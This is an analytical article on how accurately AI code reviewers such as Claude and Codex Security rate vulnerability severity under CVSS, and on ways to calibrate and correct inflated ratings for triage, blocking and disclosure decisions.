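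The advisory in GitLab's database gives the flaw a CVSS 4.0 score of 6.9, based on an attacker who needs high privileges and can seriously damage confidentiality but not integrity or availability. Equivalent settings under version 3.1 would give a score of 4.9. Removing the need for a token would raise that to 7.5, and also changing the scope would raise it to 8.6. Under version 3.1, a flaw that only exposes data can't be rated critical, so overlooking the token requirement isn't enough to explain Claude's rating. Claude must have assumed more damage or used different criteria.

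Assuming more damage is defensible. The advisory warns that the flaw exposes password files and access tokens for other systems if MinIO runs as the root user inside a container, which was long the default in the official image. An attacker could use those tokens to do more than read data. The maintainers nevertheless rated damage to other systems as "none" in their vector. Careful scorers could disagree here about how far to follow a chain of consequences, as Feng and colleagues' models and Huntr did.

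If the November matrix includes the MinIO bug, it is one of the 110 bugs rated critical that a firm lowered to high, so it counts as an error of one band. Compared with the maintainers' rating, the same critical rating is two bands too high.

### Anthropic's explanation and the missing vectors

Anthropic says the firms' ratings tend to be lower than Claude's because the firms take into account severity rules specific to each project. Maintainers often apply such rules, but Claude can't see them when it rates a bug.

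Some projects do have such rules, as curl and Firefox show below, but they don't explain the Temporal and MinIO downgrades well. Those downgrades depended largely on what the attacker needs beforehand, which is a fact about the flaw and belongs in any severity rating. Some of these facts are hard to find in source code, though a reviewer with the whole MinIO codebase should be able to see that the request requires a root token. Project rules also don't necessarily lower ratings, so their existence alone doesn't explain why Claude's errors tend to be overestimates.

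In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) complained in June, and again in September, that the ledger gives severity labels from up to three sources but no CVSS metrics for any of them. Without these metrics, outsiders can't tell whether Claude usually misjudges the attacker's access or the damage, and those errors need different remedies. For MinIO, only the maintainers' CVSS metrics are public.

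Without the vectors, we also can't tell whether everyone used the same standard. Six firms reviewed the findings, and Garrity points out that the assessors may have used different methods. He later suggested that the model was probably making a generic judgement, without a prompt written by a severity expert. That is possible, but he offers no evidence.

The labels will soon affect maintainers more directly. For bugs reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days before disclosure for critical and high bugs and 45 days for others, instead of 90 days for all. Overrating a medium bug could therefore give its maintainers 15 fewer days before disclosure. Anthropic says it will generally defer to maintainers who disagree about severity, but overworked maintainers first have to notice the mistake and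 object.

### When the right answer is below "low"

None of these matrices has a column for "not a security problem". For curl, that column would contain most of the findings.

*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a Mythos scan of about 178,000 lines of curl's code in May. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, the curl team accepted one and rated it low severity. It judged three others to be false alarms about documented behaviour, and the last to be an ordinary bug. Stenberg doesn't give Mythos's severity ratings for the five, so the case tests whether the vulnerabilities were real, not whether Mythos rated their severity accurately.

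A second scan does allow a comparison. In November, curl received its first results from OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects. As told by Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the service reported 45 vulnerabilities, one of them medium and 44 low. The curl team reached these verdicts:

| curl's verdict | Scanner: medium | Scanner: low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerability, low severity | 1 | 4 |
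| Ordinary bug | 0 | 36 |
| Not a bug | 0 | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 0 | 1 |

The completely wrong finding had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

A standard four-band matrix would include only the five confirmed vulnerabilities. The scanner had 80% exact agreement on those and was never more than one band off. But curl has a fifth label, "none", which Stenberg says covers issues with no security risk or too little to rate as low. If "none" counts as a band, the matrix covers all 41 real problems, exact agreement drops to 10%, and the mean signed error is +0.90 bands.

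Part of this comes from curl's own standards. Stenberg explains that the project has been raising its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities and now treats more unlikely problems as ordinary bugs. But he also notes that 80% of this scan's reports turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of other vulnerability reports earlier in 2026. He considers the scanner's reports high in quality but thinks it labels bugs as vulnerabilities far too often.

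The scan does show progress on one weakness of older models. The models that Feng and colleagues tested rarely rated anything low, whereas this scanner rated all but one of its findings low. It may have had little opportunity to exaggerate further, because curl has few serious flaws left. In spring 2026, Stenberg wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that the project's most recent high-severity CVE dated from October 2023.

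### Firefox's severity rules

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has rules that push ratings in the other direction. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives the company's own ratings of 271 bugs that the model found and Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150:

| Mozilla's rating | What it means | Bugs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | As for high, but already public or in use by attackers | 0 |
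| High | Normal use, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it | 180 |
| Moderate | Would be high, but the victim has to take unusual and complex steps | 80 |
| Low | Annoying but far from harmful, such as a safe crash | 11 |

Two-thirds of the bugs were high severity, but Mozilla doesn't report how Claude rated them, so we can't tell from this figure how often Claude's ratings were right.

Mozilla also has an unusually low threshold for rating a bug "high". It generally doesn't build an attack to find out whether a bug is exploitable. If a testing tool reports certain memory errors, such as the program using memory it has already released, Mozilla assumes a determined attacker could exploit them. It does this to avoid dismissing dangerous bugs and to give its engineers more time to find and fix other bugs. When models did something similar, treating possible harm as demonstrated harm,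 Feng and colleagues counted it as an error.

Mozilla can therefore rate a bug high even if that bug alone isn't enough to take over the browser. Firefox runs website code in a sandbox, and an attacker usually has to combine several bugs to escape it. An AI reviewer that takes the sandbox into account might have good reasons to rate a bug medium, but that rating could still be too low by Mozilla's rules.

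The critical label causes the opposite problem. Mozilla makes no technical distinction between critical and high, and uses "critical" only for bugs that are already public or under attack. A bug that an AI reviewer has just discovered is normally neither, so if the reviewer calls it critical, a tester using Mozilla's ratings will count that as inflated by at least one band, however dangerous the bug is. The reviewer can't learn this convention from the code, so Anthropic's explanation about project rules fits this case well.

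A tester also has to ask what "confirmed" means, as an earlier batch of Firefox reports shows. Anthropic had sent Mozilla 112 reports based on the work of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Carlini and colleagues write that all of them were true positives. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Mozilla issued 22 CVEs for security-sensitive bugs from that batch and rated 14 of them high. The other reports, about 90, described real bugs that Mozilla didn't treat as security problems. If a severity test left them out, it would miss any inflated security ratings Claude had given them.

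## Correcting ratings that run too high

If an AI reviewer overrates severity, a team can try changing the reviewer's instructions and the facts it receives. The team can also keep the ratings as they are and use past results to estimate how severe the issues given each label usually are. Changing the instructions and facts is worth trying first because it can correct individual ratings, while past results only correct the average.

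### Computing the score outside the model

The easiest change is to have the model fill in only the vector and let software compute the score and the band. Feng and colleagues recommend this because it removes arithmetic errors. It also keeps the label consistent with the vector. In the earlier test of Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from 2024, this change more than doubled the share of correct bands but made the scores less accurate.

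Predicting the eight answers and calculating the score with the formula doesn't remove inflation and can add to it. Dixit and colleagues trained two simple word-count models on the same descriptions, one to predict the score directly and one to predict the eight answers. The directly predicted scores were 0.08 points too high on average, and the scores calculated from the predicted answers were 0.33 points too high.

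For example, suppose a flaw scores 9.8 if the attacker needs neither a login nor a victim's help, and the model assigns each of these conditions a probability of 60%. The most likely answer to both questions is "none", so the vector gives 9.8, which is critical. But needing either one would lower the rating to high. If the two answers are independent, the probability that the flaw is critical is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so "high" is the better label. A tool that has a probability for each answer could calculate the probability of each severity band and report the most likely one, though neither team tested this.

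### Supplying facts that the code doesn't show

Code rarely shows who can reach a service, what privileges it runs with, or what the project counts as a vulnerability. A team can give the reviewer these facts in writing before each scan. For example, the team might write that the service accepts connections only from the internal network, that it runs as an ordinary user, and that the project treats crashes caused by its own configuration files as ordinary bugs. The reviewer should then be less likely to assume the worst about access, misjudge scope, or label ordinary bugs as security issues.

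There is little evidence on how to correct severity ratings that run too high. Anthropic says Claude has no access to a project's severity rules when it rates a finding. An obvious test would be to give Claude those rules and have it rate the same findings again, but no result seems to be public.

Extra information doesn't help if it leaves out the fact that determines severity. Jafarikhah and colleagues added the weakness type and affected product to the descriptions of 1,000 CVEs, and accuracy hardly changed. Neither field shows who can reach the flaw.

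Software can establish some of the missing facts. Feng and colleagues point to program analysis that determines whether an application can ever reach a vulnerable function in a library it uses. A finding that it can't would provide the evidence needed for a low rating, though they warn that false alarms from the analysis could mislead the model.

Written facts also go out of date. If a company connects an internal service to the internet and nobody updates the page, the reviewer will underrate the service's flaws, and readers won't be able to tell why from the label alone. Each finding should therefore list the deployment facts behind its rating.

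### Leaving a metric undetermined

When nobody has supplied the fact a metric depends on, the reviewer can mark that metric as undetermined instead of assuming the worst. Sanvito and colleagues calculated that choosing the most severe option for every metric matches only 59.5% of NVD's answers and differs from its scores by 2.84 points on average.

Software can then compute the score for each possible answer. Take a library flaw that does full damage, where the report doesn't establish whether the attack works over a network or needs an ordinary account:

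| | No account needed | Ordinary account needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network attack | 9.8 (critical) | 8.8 (high) |
| Local attack | 8.4 (high) | 7.8 (high) |

The reviewer can report "high or critical" and ask whether outsiders can reach the function over a network. If they can't, the severity is high and nobody has to investigate the account.

The obvious risk is that the model marks too much as undetermined, as happened in a small trial by Feng and colleagues.

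### A structured report

The form designed for the trial separates what an attacker can do by exploiting the flaw, what the demonstration showed, and what the reporter claims would follow. The form quotes the reporter's claims, but the model isn't supposed to score them. Other fields cover the component's authority, who controls the input, the conditions for an attack, and the facts that the report doesn't establish.

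A model that hadn't seen the published scores converted four bug bounty reports into this form. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 then scored both the original and converted reports. Haiku had no tools, while Opus had a Python interpreter and the CVSS specification.

Opus had inferred an account takeover from the original report about changing an email address without a password, and scored the flaw 6.1. With the form, it still mentioned a possible takeover but rated the damage lower and gave 4.2. Its score also fell from 9.1 to 7.5 for a path traversal, where the loss of availability was only a claim, and from 9.8 to 7.8 for a code injection, where the form described a local caller.

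A lower score isn't necessarily better. The published scores for the code injection are 9.4 and 9.8, so the form moved Opus's score further from both. For the email flaw, the lower score of 4.2 is closer to NVD's 3.5 but further from Huntr's 8.1.

The result also depends heavily on how the form is worded. An earlier version of the form for the email flaw included a remark that the reporter had not claimed a takeover, and Opus scored it 2.4. That remark changed the score by 1.8 points, almost as much as the 1.9-point difference between the original report and the final form.

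The form also made Haiku stop tracing the possible damage from the path traversal too early. Haiku gave the flaw 4.0, scoring only what the demonstration had done, which was create a file. The form described control over a file's contents as conditional, and the demonstration hadn't overwritten anything. Both models handled two command execution flaws better. They rated the damage as total because an attacker could run any command, even though the demonstrations had only caused a ten-second delay or created an empty file.

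Rating a flaw by what an attacker can do after exploiting it seems sensible, but a team still has to decide exactly how far to follow the consequences and apply the same rule to the reference ratings.

The form increased the number of metrics that Haiku marked as undetermined from 10 to 26, out of 32 across four reports. A person would have had to settle most of the metrics. A tool could limit this by allowing the mark only when the possible answers lead to different severity bands.

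### Rules in the prompt

In a larger test of written scoring rules, *Knowledge-Driven Large Language Models for Automating CVSS Score Prediction*, Mirtaheri, Majd and colleagues (2025) turned the definition of each CVSS metric into a decision tree and each path through the tree into a plain instruction. One instruction is to answer "adjacent" for attack vector if the attacker must be on a nearby network, such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth.

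They tested five models, each on 100 CVE descriptions per metric, with a simple prompt and with the rules. GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, improved from 59.4% to 82.6% on average:

| Metric | Simple prompt | With rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack vector | 82% | 90% |
| Attack complexity | 60% | 83% |
| Privileges required | 74% | 86% |
| User interaction | 87% | 90% |
| Scope | 42% | 70% |
| Confidentiality | 39% | 76% |
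| Integrity | 37% | 74% |
| Availability | 54% | 92% |

The gain is much too large to be due to chance, but part of it may come from a weak baseline. The test sets were balanced, presumably with equal numbers of each answer, so random guessing would score about 50% on scope and 33% each on confidentiality and integrity. GPT-4o with the simple prompt did worse than guessing on scope and barely better on the other two.

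Sanvito and colleagues found no such benefit from adding FIRST's definitions to the prompt. GPT-4o averaged 75.7% with just the names of the metric and its options, and 75.0% with the definitions. Step-by-step questions may help where definitions don't, but the two studies used different test sets.

A model can rate individual metrics more accurately and still produce worse overall scores. Under CVSS 4.0, the definitions raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini from 71.5% to 78.0% but increased its average score error from 1.19 to 2.10 points. Mirtaheri and colleagues measured accuracy on each metric separately, so their results don't show whether the rules reduced score inflation.

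A rule can also be wrong, and the model will then repeat the mistake consistently. For example, the decision tree for attack complexity considers the attacker's skill, although FIRST tells scorers to assume that the attacker has the necessary knowledge. Someone who knows the CVSS documents should check the rules before a team uses them. Current models may also gain less from the rules than GPT-4o did.

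### Training and combining models

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned four small models from 2023 and 2024 on about 4,000 bug bounty reports. These are the shares of correct bands on their 240 test reports:

| Model | Best prompt | Fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38.8% | 50.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 42.1% | 34.2% |

Three improved and one got worse. Qwen's 56.3% came after an extra round of training. The researchers call that figure an optimistic upper bound because they chose the training settings based on results from these same reports.

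Fine-tuning a small model takes little compute. Dixit and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-mini in two and a half hours on one Apple chip, but the trained model still overrated severity.

Giving rare severity levels more weight in training seems to be a more direct way to correct inflated ratings. When Dixit and colleagues did this with their word-count classifier, it recognised 19.2% of low-severity flaws, up from 6.2%. Based on its published recall and F1, it rated about 5,600 flaws critical, down from 7,755 and much closer to NVD's 4,800. Overall accuracy stayed at 67.1%, but the classifier recognised only 57% of the flaws that NVD rated critical, down from 73%.

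Sanvito and colleagues' *AutoCVSS* compared trained models with prompted ones. With plenty of scored examples, the best small trained model got 92.9% of the answers right, slightly more than GPT-4o with 24 similar examples in its prompt. With only about a tenth of the data, using whichever method was best for each metric got 92.2% right, against 92.1% for the best trained model alone, but the average score error was slightly larger (0.68 points instead of 0.63).

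Combining general-purpose models also helped only slightly, because they share so many mistakes. When Jafarikhah and colleagues combined six models, scope improved by three points over the best single model and the other metrics by about one point or less. A second model is probably more useful for finding doubtful ratings, where it disagrees with the first, than for replacing them.

### Reproducing the flaw

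A reviewer can also run the attack on a copy of the software in an isolated sandbox. OpenAI's help page for its reviewer, *Codex Security*, describes such a validation step.

A successful attack proves the flaw is real and shows what the attacker gains. It also tests assumptions about access, like the one behind Claude's critical rating for Temporal. The test record should list every credential and setting the tester supplied, because otherwise an attack that works only with an administrator's token would look easy.

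The sandbox doesn't show how customers deploy the software, including whether their servers are open to the internet. If a storage server runs as root in the test, an attacker may be able to read password files that a server with fewer permissions couldn't access. A failed attack is only weak evidence against a flaw, since the sandbox may lack the right hardware or configuration. It should lower the reviewer's confidence that the flaw exists but leave the severity rating unchanged.

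It is unclear how much reproducing an issue improves its severity rating. The firms that Anthropic hires reproduce each issue and rated fewer findings critical than Claude did, but they also apply project rules, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the difference comes from reproduction.

### Turning labels into probabilities

If the ratings still run high, a team can count how often each label was right in the past. This is the November comparison from Anthropic's dashboard, with each row converted to percentages:

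| Claude's label | Findings | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | 302 | 56% | 36% | 3% | 5% |
| High | 1,128 | 1% | 96% | 2% | 1% |
| Medium | 404 | Under 1% | 8% | 91% | Under 1% |
| Low | 34 | 9% | 0% | 12% | 79% |

If this table holds for a team that expects 50 critical labels next month, the team can plan for about 28 critical flaws, 18 high ones and four lower ones. The bottom row is much less reliable than the top row because its 9% comes from three findings. The true share could be between about 3% and 23%.

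Lowering every label by one band would make the ratings for these findings less accurate. Exact agreement would fall from 88% to 9%, and the mean signed error would change from +0.08 to −0.90, because most of the labels were already right.

Lowering only the critical labels to high would also be a mistake. Exact agreement would fall to 85%, because "critical" is the most likely band for a finding that Claude labels critical. The 170 flaws that the firms also rated critical would be hard to pick out of a much longer list of high ones. Keeping the label and showing the 56% beside it is better.

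### When the table stops applying

The percentages depend on whose ratings count as correct. When Echo compared a small set of Claude's ratings with maintainers' ratings and independent CVSS scores, only one of Claude's eight critical labels held up. Anthropic generally defers to maintainers when the two disagree about severity, so maintainers' ratings are the better reference for predicting the outcome of a disclosure.

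Corrections also depend on whether someone has already removed the false alarms. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* criticized Anthropic's early agreement figure for not showing how often the model had mistakenly flagged code. A correction table for unchecked findings therefore needs an extra column for false alarms. By Anthropic's May figures, a finding that Claude labelled high or critical had a 62% chance of deserving one of those labels, a 28% chance of being real but less severe, and a 9% chance of being false.

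The accuracy of a severity label also depends on the project. In Anthropic's table, 79% of the findings labelled low were in fact low. In the November scan of curl, only four of the 44 findings labelled low (9%) were low-severity vulnerabilities by the maintainers' standard.

Even a reviewer that judges flaws equally well in every project will need different tables for projects with different shares of critical flaws. In the November data, Claude labeled as critical 90% of the flaws that the firms rated critical and 7.9% of the others. Critical flaws made up about 10% of that set, so the label was right 56% of the time. If they made up 3% of another project's flaws, Claude would correctly label 27 of 1,000 findings critical and wrongly label 76 critical, so the label would be right 26% of the time.

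A new model version can make the table obsolete. Anthropic's dashboard combines findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models, so its 56% may not describe any one of them. If OpenAI did cut over-reported severity by more than 90%, a customer who kept discounting Codex Security's labels by the old error rate would underrate serious flaws. After each update, a team should have the new version rate a saved set of findings and rebuild the table if the ratings have changed.

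### Confidence in individual findings

The table gives all critical findings the same 56%, so it can't show which ones are doubtful. A tool needs a confidence value for each finding to show that.

Lin and colleagues studied a related problem, predicting whether a code change written by a model is correct. They tested 14 models on fixing bugs, fixing security flaws and responding to review comments. The usual approach takes an average of the probabilities that the model assigned to the pieces of text (tokens) in its answer. It then converts that raw confidence *s* into a probability with Platt scaling:

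Probability correct = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × s + b))

where past cases determine *a* and *b*. Lin and colleagues found that the lowest probability of any single token was a better starting point than the average. Most of a code change is easy to predict, and one wrong choice can ruin it.

Grouping similar cases and fitting a separate formula for each group also improved results, more for responses to review comments than for the two kinds of repair. Fitting one formula to all cases assumes that the same raw confidence means the same thing in each.

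Both ideas could apply to severity, though this study didn't test that. A tool could look at the probability of the least certain of the eight CVSS answers, since one wrong answer can change the severity band. It could also keep separate tables for different kinds of flaw, such as memory errors and cross-site scripting.

But splitting the data leaves fewer findings in each group. Ten kinds of flaw and four labels make 40 groups, many of them nearly empty. Lin and colleagues avoided two more-flexible calibration methods because these tend to fit chance patterns in small datasets.

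A team can reduce this problem by blending its own results with a broader table. For example, if two of its last ten critical labels were right and the broader table gives 56%, counting the table as ten extra labels produces an estimate of (2 + 5.6) ÷ 20 = 38%. Once the team has 100 labels of its own, 20 of them right, the estimate becomes (20 + 5.6) ÷ 110 = 23%, close to its own rate of 20%. The weight of ten is a matter of judgement, and it should be smaller if the broader table comes from a different model or a very different kind of software.

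## Setting the standard for each use

Even corrected ratings will sometimes be wrong, so a team has to decide how much error it can accept. That decision matters more as AI writes more of the code, because fewer people know the code well enough to notice a wrong label. *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, an article by the security consultancy SRLabs, cites a survey in which only 48% of developers said they always check AI-assisted code before committing it.

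### Three candidate standards

A team could require the AI reviewer to rate severity at least as well as a typical human scorer, since a person is usually the alternative. If the AI's errors are no more frequent, no larger and no more one-sided than that person's, the team loses nothing by switching and can rate far more findings.

But matching human scorers is a low standard. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, they matched the published severity band only 55% of the time on contentious flaws. That may be tolerable when colleagues check the scores, but not when a team closes a finding based on the label alone. An AI reviewer could also match people's overall accuracy while making more of the most harmful errors.

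Another option is to require the reviewer to match the maintainer's severity rating. The maintainer knows how people use the software, decides which problems count as vulnerabilities, and usually has to write the fix. A reviewer that predicts the maintainer's rating will cause fewer disputes. But maintainers have reasons to rate flaws low, and some of their conventions, such as Mozilla's use of "critical", have little to do with danger. Inside a company, the maintainer is often the team whose release a high rating would delay. And if AI wrote the code, the maintainer may not understand it much better than the reviewer. SRLabs warns that AI-written business logic often lacks an explanation of its intent from a person responsible for the code.

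The third candidate is a limit on the expected loss from wrong decisions. The team estimates the loss from each kind of wrong decision, multiplies it by how often the reviewer would cause that decision, and adds up the results. This standard treats a missed critical flaw differently from a needless review, and a reviewer can meet it for one use but not another.

One objection is that nobody knows the costs, because serious attacks are rare and the damage varies enormously. A team that wants to ship can therefore pick a figure that justifies shipping. Much of the damage may also fall on customers, who have no say in the estimate.

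The other standards share these problems. Counting every mismatch equally assumes all mismatches cost the same. A team also often needs only the ratio between two costs, and it can check whether doubling or halving it changes the decision. Expected cost therefore seems the best of the three, provided someone outside the release team sets the figures. The maintainer's rating can still be the reference where project rules matter, and a comparison with a human scorer shows whether using a person instead would help.

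### Outside rules that depend on a score

Sometimes an outside body has already decided what must happen at a given severity score. Companies that handle payment cards have to scan their systems for vulnerabilities at least once every three months. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Can entities be PCI DSS compliant if they have performed vulnerability scans*, a passing external scan generally has no vulnerability with a CVSS score of 4.0 or higher. But for internal scans, Young explains in *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS*, companies deal with flaws according to the risk they themselves assign.

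For an external scan, then, only the boundary between low and medium matters, so rating a medium flaw critical doesn't change the result. An AI reviewer's own label will rarely count anyway, because the card rules prescribe which scores to use. Praetorian's *PCI ASV CVSS Scoring Engine and Pass/Fail Gate*, the documentation for a scanning product, lists the prescribed order, with NVD's scores first and the scanning company's own calculation last. NVD's analysts no longer score every record, so scanning companies may have to use their own calculations more often.

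The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies that an organisation has basic security controls. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026), the current requirements from the National Cyber Security Centre, sets a 14-day deadline for installing an update in any of three cases:

- the vendor describes the flaw as critical or high risk
- the flaw has a CVSS version 3 base score of 7 or above
- the vendor gives no details of severity

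The 14-day deadline has been a strict requirement since April 2026, according to TechRadar's *Avoiding the auto-fail under cyber essentials’ new rules*. If a vendor publishes an AI reviewer's inflated label, such as "high" for a flaw scored 6.8, every certified customer must therefore install the update within that time.

The US government has moved away from severity scores. In June, CISA (2026) issued BOD 26-04, a directive that bases federal agencies' patching deadlines on four factors: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether attackers are known to have used the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, reports that agencies no longer have to use CVSS to set priorities. They have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws and must also check for signs of intrusion,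 while some low-risk flaws can wait until a system's next major upgrade. Agencies must meet these deadlines in every case from about 7 December 2026.

FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, announced in June that it would make matching rules mandatory on the same date, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. Cloud providers have to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise.

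A team working under these rules should test its reviewer on the four factors, because a correct severity band doesn't determine the deadline. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) tested language models that are now more than a year old on similar questions from SSVC, the decision tree described earlier, and concluded that they weren't yet reliable enough to replace analysts.

### When to block a change

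A build system should block a change if

chance that the flaw is serious × cost of shipping a serious flaw > cost of delay

Suppose a company counts high and critical flaws as serious. Shipping one costs it $20,000 on average, including the emergency repair and the small chance of a very expensive attack. Blocking a change costs $2,000 in delay and expert time, and the expert who reviews it always judges it correctly. Blocking is then worthwhile if the flaw has more than a 10% chance of being serious.

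The chances can come from past results. This table uses Anthropic's November comparison between Claude and the security firms:

| Claude's label | Firm's rating was high or critical | Expected cost of shipping | Block? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | 92.7% | $18,500 | Yes |
| High | 96.9% | $19,400 | Yes |
| Medium | 8.7% | $1,700 | No |
| Low | 8.8% | $1,800 | No |

Under these assumptions, the company is right to block only high and critical findings, but medium and low findings come close to the threshold for blocking. If delay cost $1,000 instead of $2,000, the company should block them too, although the figure for low findings comes from only 34 cases.

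A reviewer can inflate severity much more at the top of the scale before blocking on its high ratings stops being worthwhile. In Anthropic's May figures, only 62% of the findings that Claude rated high or critical turned out to be both real and serious, but that is still far above 10%.

The risk of a serious problem also grows with the number of findings in a change. If a change has two medium findings and their errors are independent, there is about a 17% chance that at least one is serious. The company should block that change, even though neither finding alone would justify blocking it. A build system that checks only the highest label would let it through.

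The same assumptions give the total cost of wrong decisions. If each of the 1,868 findings in the November comparison were in a separate change, the company would needlessly block 57 changes, at $2,000 each. It would also ship 38 serious flaws, each costing $18,000 more than blocking the change would have. The total is $798,000, or about $427 per finding, and 86% of it comes from the underrated flaws. A company with a limit of $450 per finding would accept the reviewer for this use.

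The first option to consider, though, is ignoring the labels and blocking every change that has a finding. That would cost $489 per finding, only about $60 more than using Claude's severity ratings. The difference is small because three-quarters of these findings were serious. In a codebase with mostly minor flaws, blocking everything would waste much more money, so good labels would be worth more.

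These figures assume that enough experts are always available, which is rarely true. SRLabs calls expert time spent on context, reachability and impact the scarce resource in this kind of work. The firms gave a lower rating to 132 of the findings that Claude rated critical. If an expert needs four hours for each, those findings take 528 hours, or about 13 working weeks. Experts can correct an overrated finding when they read it, but they may never open an underrated one. Inflation makes this more likely because experts take longer to reach the lower bands.

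Blocking also requires the reviewer to find the same flaws each time. In Tenable's *30 days with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), a security company's account of scanning its own code, repeated runs on the same version of the code gave different findings. Each run turned up about half as many new issues as the one before. By that pattern, one run finds half of what the model could find, and three runs find seven-eighths. Tenable's 71 runs in June cost an average of $588 each. The report suggests that some teams should scan periodically instead of at every commit.

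### Queues, deadlines and unread findings

Ordering a queue requires the least accuracy, as long as somebody eventually reads every finding. A wrong label then only causes a delay, and matching a typical human scorer is a sensible minimum. The most useful measure is how many serious flaws the team reaches in the time it has. If the team can read 200 of 1,000 findings, it can compare the number of serious flaws in the AI reviewer's top 200 with the number in a person's top 200, or in a random 200.

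But many queues never empty. Findings at the bottom that nobody reaches are in effect closed unread, so they need a much stricter standard.

Anthropic's 2027 disclosure policy sets a deadline of 30 days for critical and high flaws and 45 for others. Only the boundary between medium and high affects the deadline, so Claude's overuse of the critical label makes no difference. Because the policy generally defers to maintainers on severity, their rating is the natural standard. In Garrity's comparison, maintainers lowered at least 44% of Claude's high and critical ratings to medium or below, so Claude's label isn't accurate enough to set a deadline by itself.

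The best argument against deferring to maintainers is that they can gain 15 days by rating a high-severity flaw as medium. The policy limits the damage by setting a seven-day target for any flaw that attackers are already using, whatever the maintainer's rating. Maintainers who are making progress can also ask for 14 more days, so they have less reason to argue about the rating.

If maintainers don't respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator and then publish when the deadline expires. In that case, nobody from the project will have checked the severity label that set the deadline. Anthropic says a human researcher has generally reviewed each report it sends, but most of the findings it had reported by November hadn't gone through an outside firm. A person should confirm a high or critical rating before the 30-day period starts.

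Closing low-rated findings unread needs the strictest standard, because no later step will correct a mistake. If checking a low-rated finding costs $400 and missing a serious flaw costs $20,000, as before, closing the finding unread makes sense only if it has less than a 2% chance of being serious. The 9% for Claude's low findings in the November comparison comes from a tiny sample, but it doesn't support closing such findings unread.

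The scan of curl looks more encouraging, since the maintainers rated none of its 44 low findings above low. But 44 findings are only enough to suggest that fewer than about 7% of low findings are serious flaws.

### Minor flaws that combine

An audit that checks low-rated findings one at a time can also miss attacks that combine several of them. Tenable reports that Claude Mythos Preview built a working exploit from issues that individually looked like "low-severity noise", and says such issues tend to stay unfixed in a backlog when people triage them separately. Tenable sells security products and doesn't say how often this happened, but the basic point is sound. For example, one flaw might let an attacker overwrite memory only if they know where to write, and another might reveal that location.

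It's better to rate each flaw by itself and give a separate rating to any combination that someone can describe step by step. Almost any flaw could be part of some imaginable attack, so rating every minor flaw as if the attacker had everything else an attack would need would bring back the kind of inflation that Feng and colleagues found.

Checking combinations by hand isn't practical, since 100 findings make 4,950 pairs. A team could record what each flaw requires and what it gives the attacker, then have software or a model look for flaws that an attacker could combine. The search should include closed findings, because a flaw discovered later may combine with one of them. A team that can't do this has a good reason not to close findings unread in its most important systems.

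### Whether the AI's label sways human raters

Seeing the AI's severity label may influence the people who supply the reference ratings, as it may have influenced the firms in Anthropic's comparison. No published study seems to have measured this effect on security experts, but studies of related tasks suggest that it could occur.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers assign themes to quotes from community conversations. The researchers used the workers' majority choices as the correct answers for scoring GPT-4. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 when the workers hadn't seen its suggestions and 0.79 when they had, although its answers were the same. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI barely changed how often they followed them. An effect of that size could make a mediocre AI reviewer's severity judgments look good, though experts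 may be harder to influence than crowdworkers.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed small programs, sometimes starting from a review by GPT-4. Developers who started from its review kept 89% of the issues it had reported and mostly looked at the places it had pointed to. They found more low-severity issues than developers who worked without it, but no more high-severity ones, and they saved no time.

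People can also be biased against AI. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) had 111 master's students and 14 professionals choose between two patches for each of four vulnerabilities. After each choice, they told participants that a person had written one patch and AI the other, although AI had written both. Most participants ignored this information, but those who switched tended to choose the patch they believed a person had written.

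The results don't necessarily conflict. In the patch experiment, people could switch to a supposedly human alternative, whereas someone triaging a finding usually sees only the AI's label. Triage is therefore closer to the other two experiments, so experts are probably more likely to move towards the label than away from it. Testers can remove both effects by hiding the label, without knowing which one applies.

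### When similar models write and review the code

If one model writes code on a false assumption, such as that only trusted services can call a function, a similar model may make the same assumption when it reviews the code, and so miss the flaw or rate its severity too low. This is plausible, but there seems to be no published test of whether models underrate flaws in code that they or similar models wrote.

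The closest evidence is about finding errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, according to the study's logs. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review each by that model and a different one found 56.7%.

The mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from adding a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. The experiment also used planted errors, so it can't show whether a model tends to miss its own mistakes.

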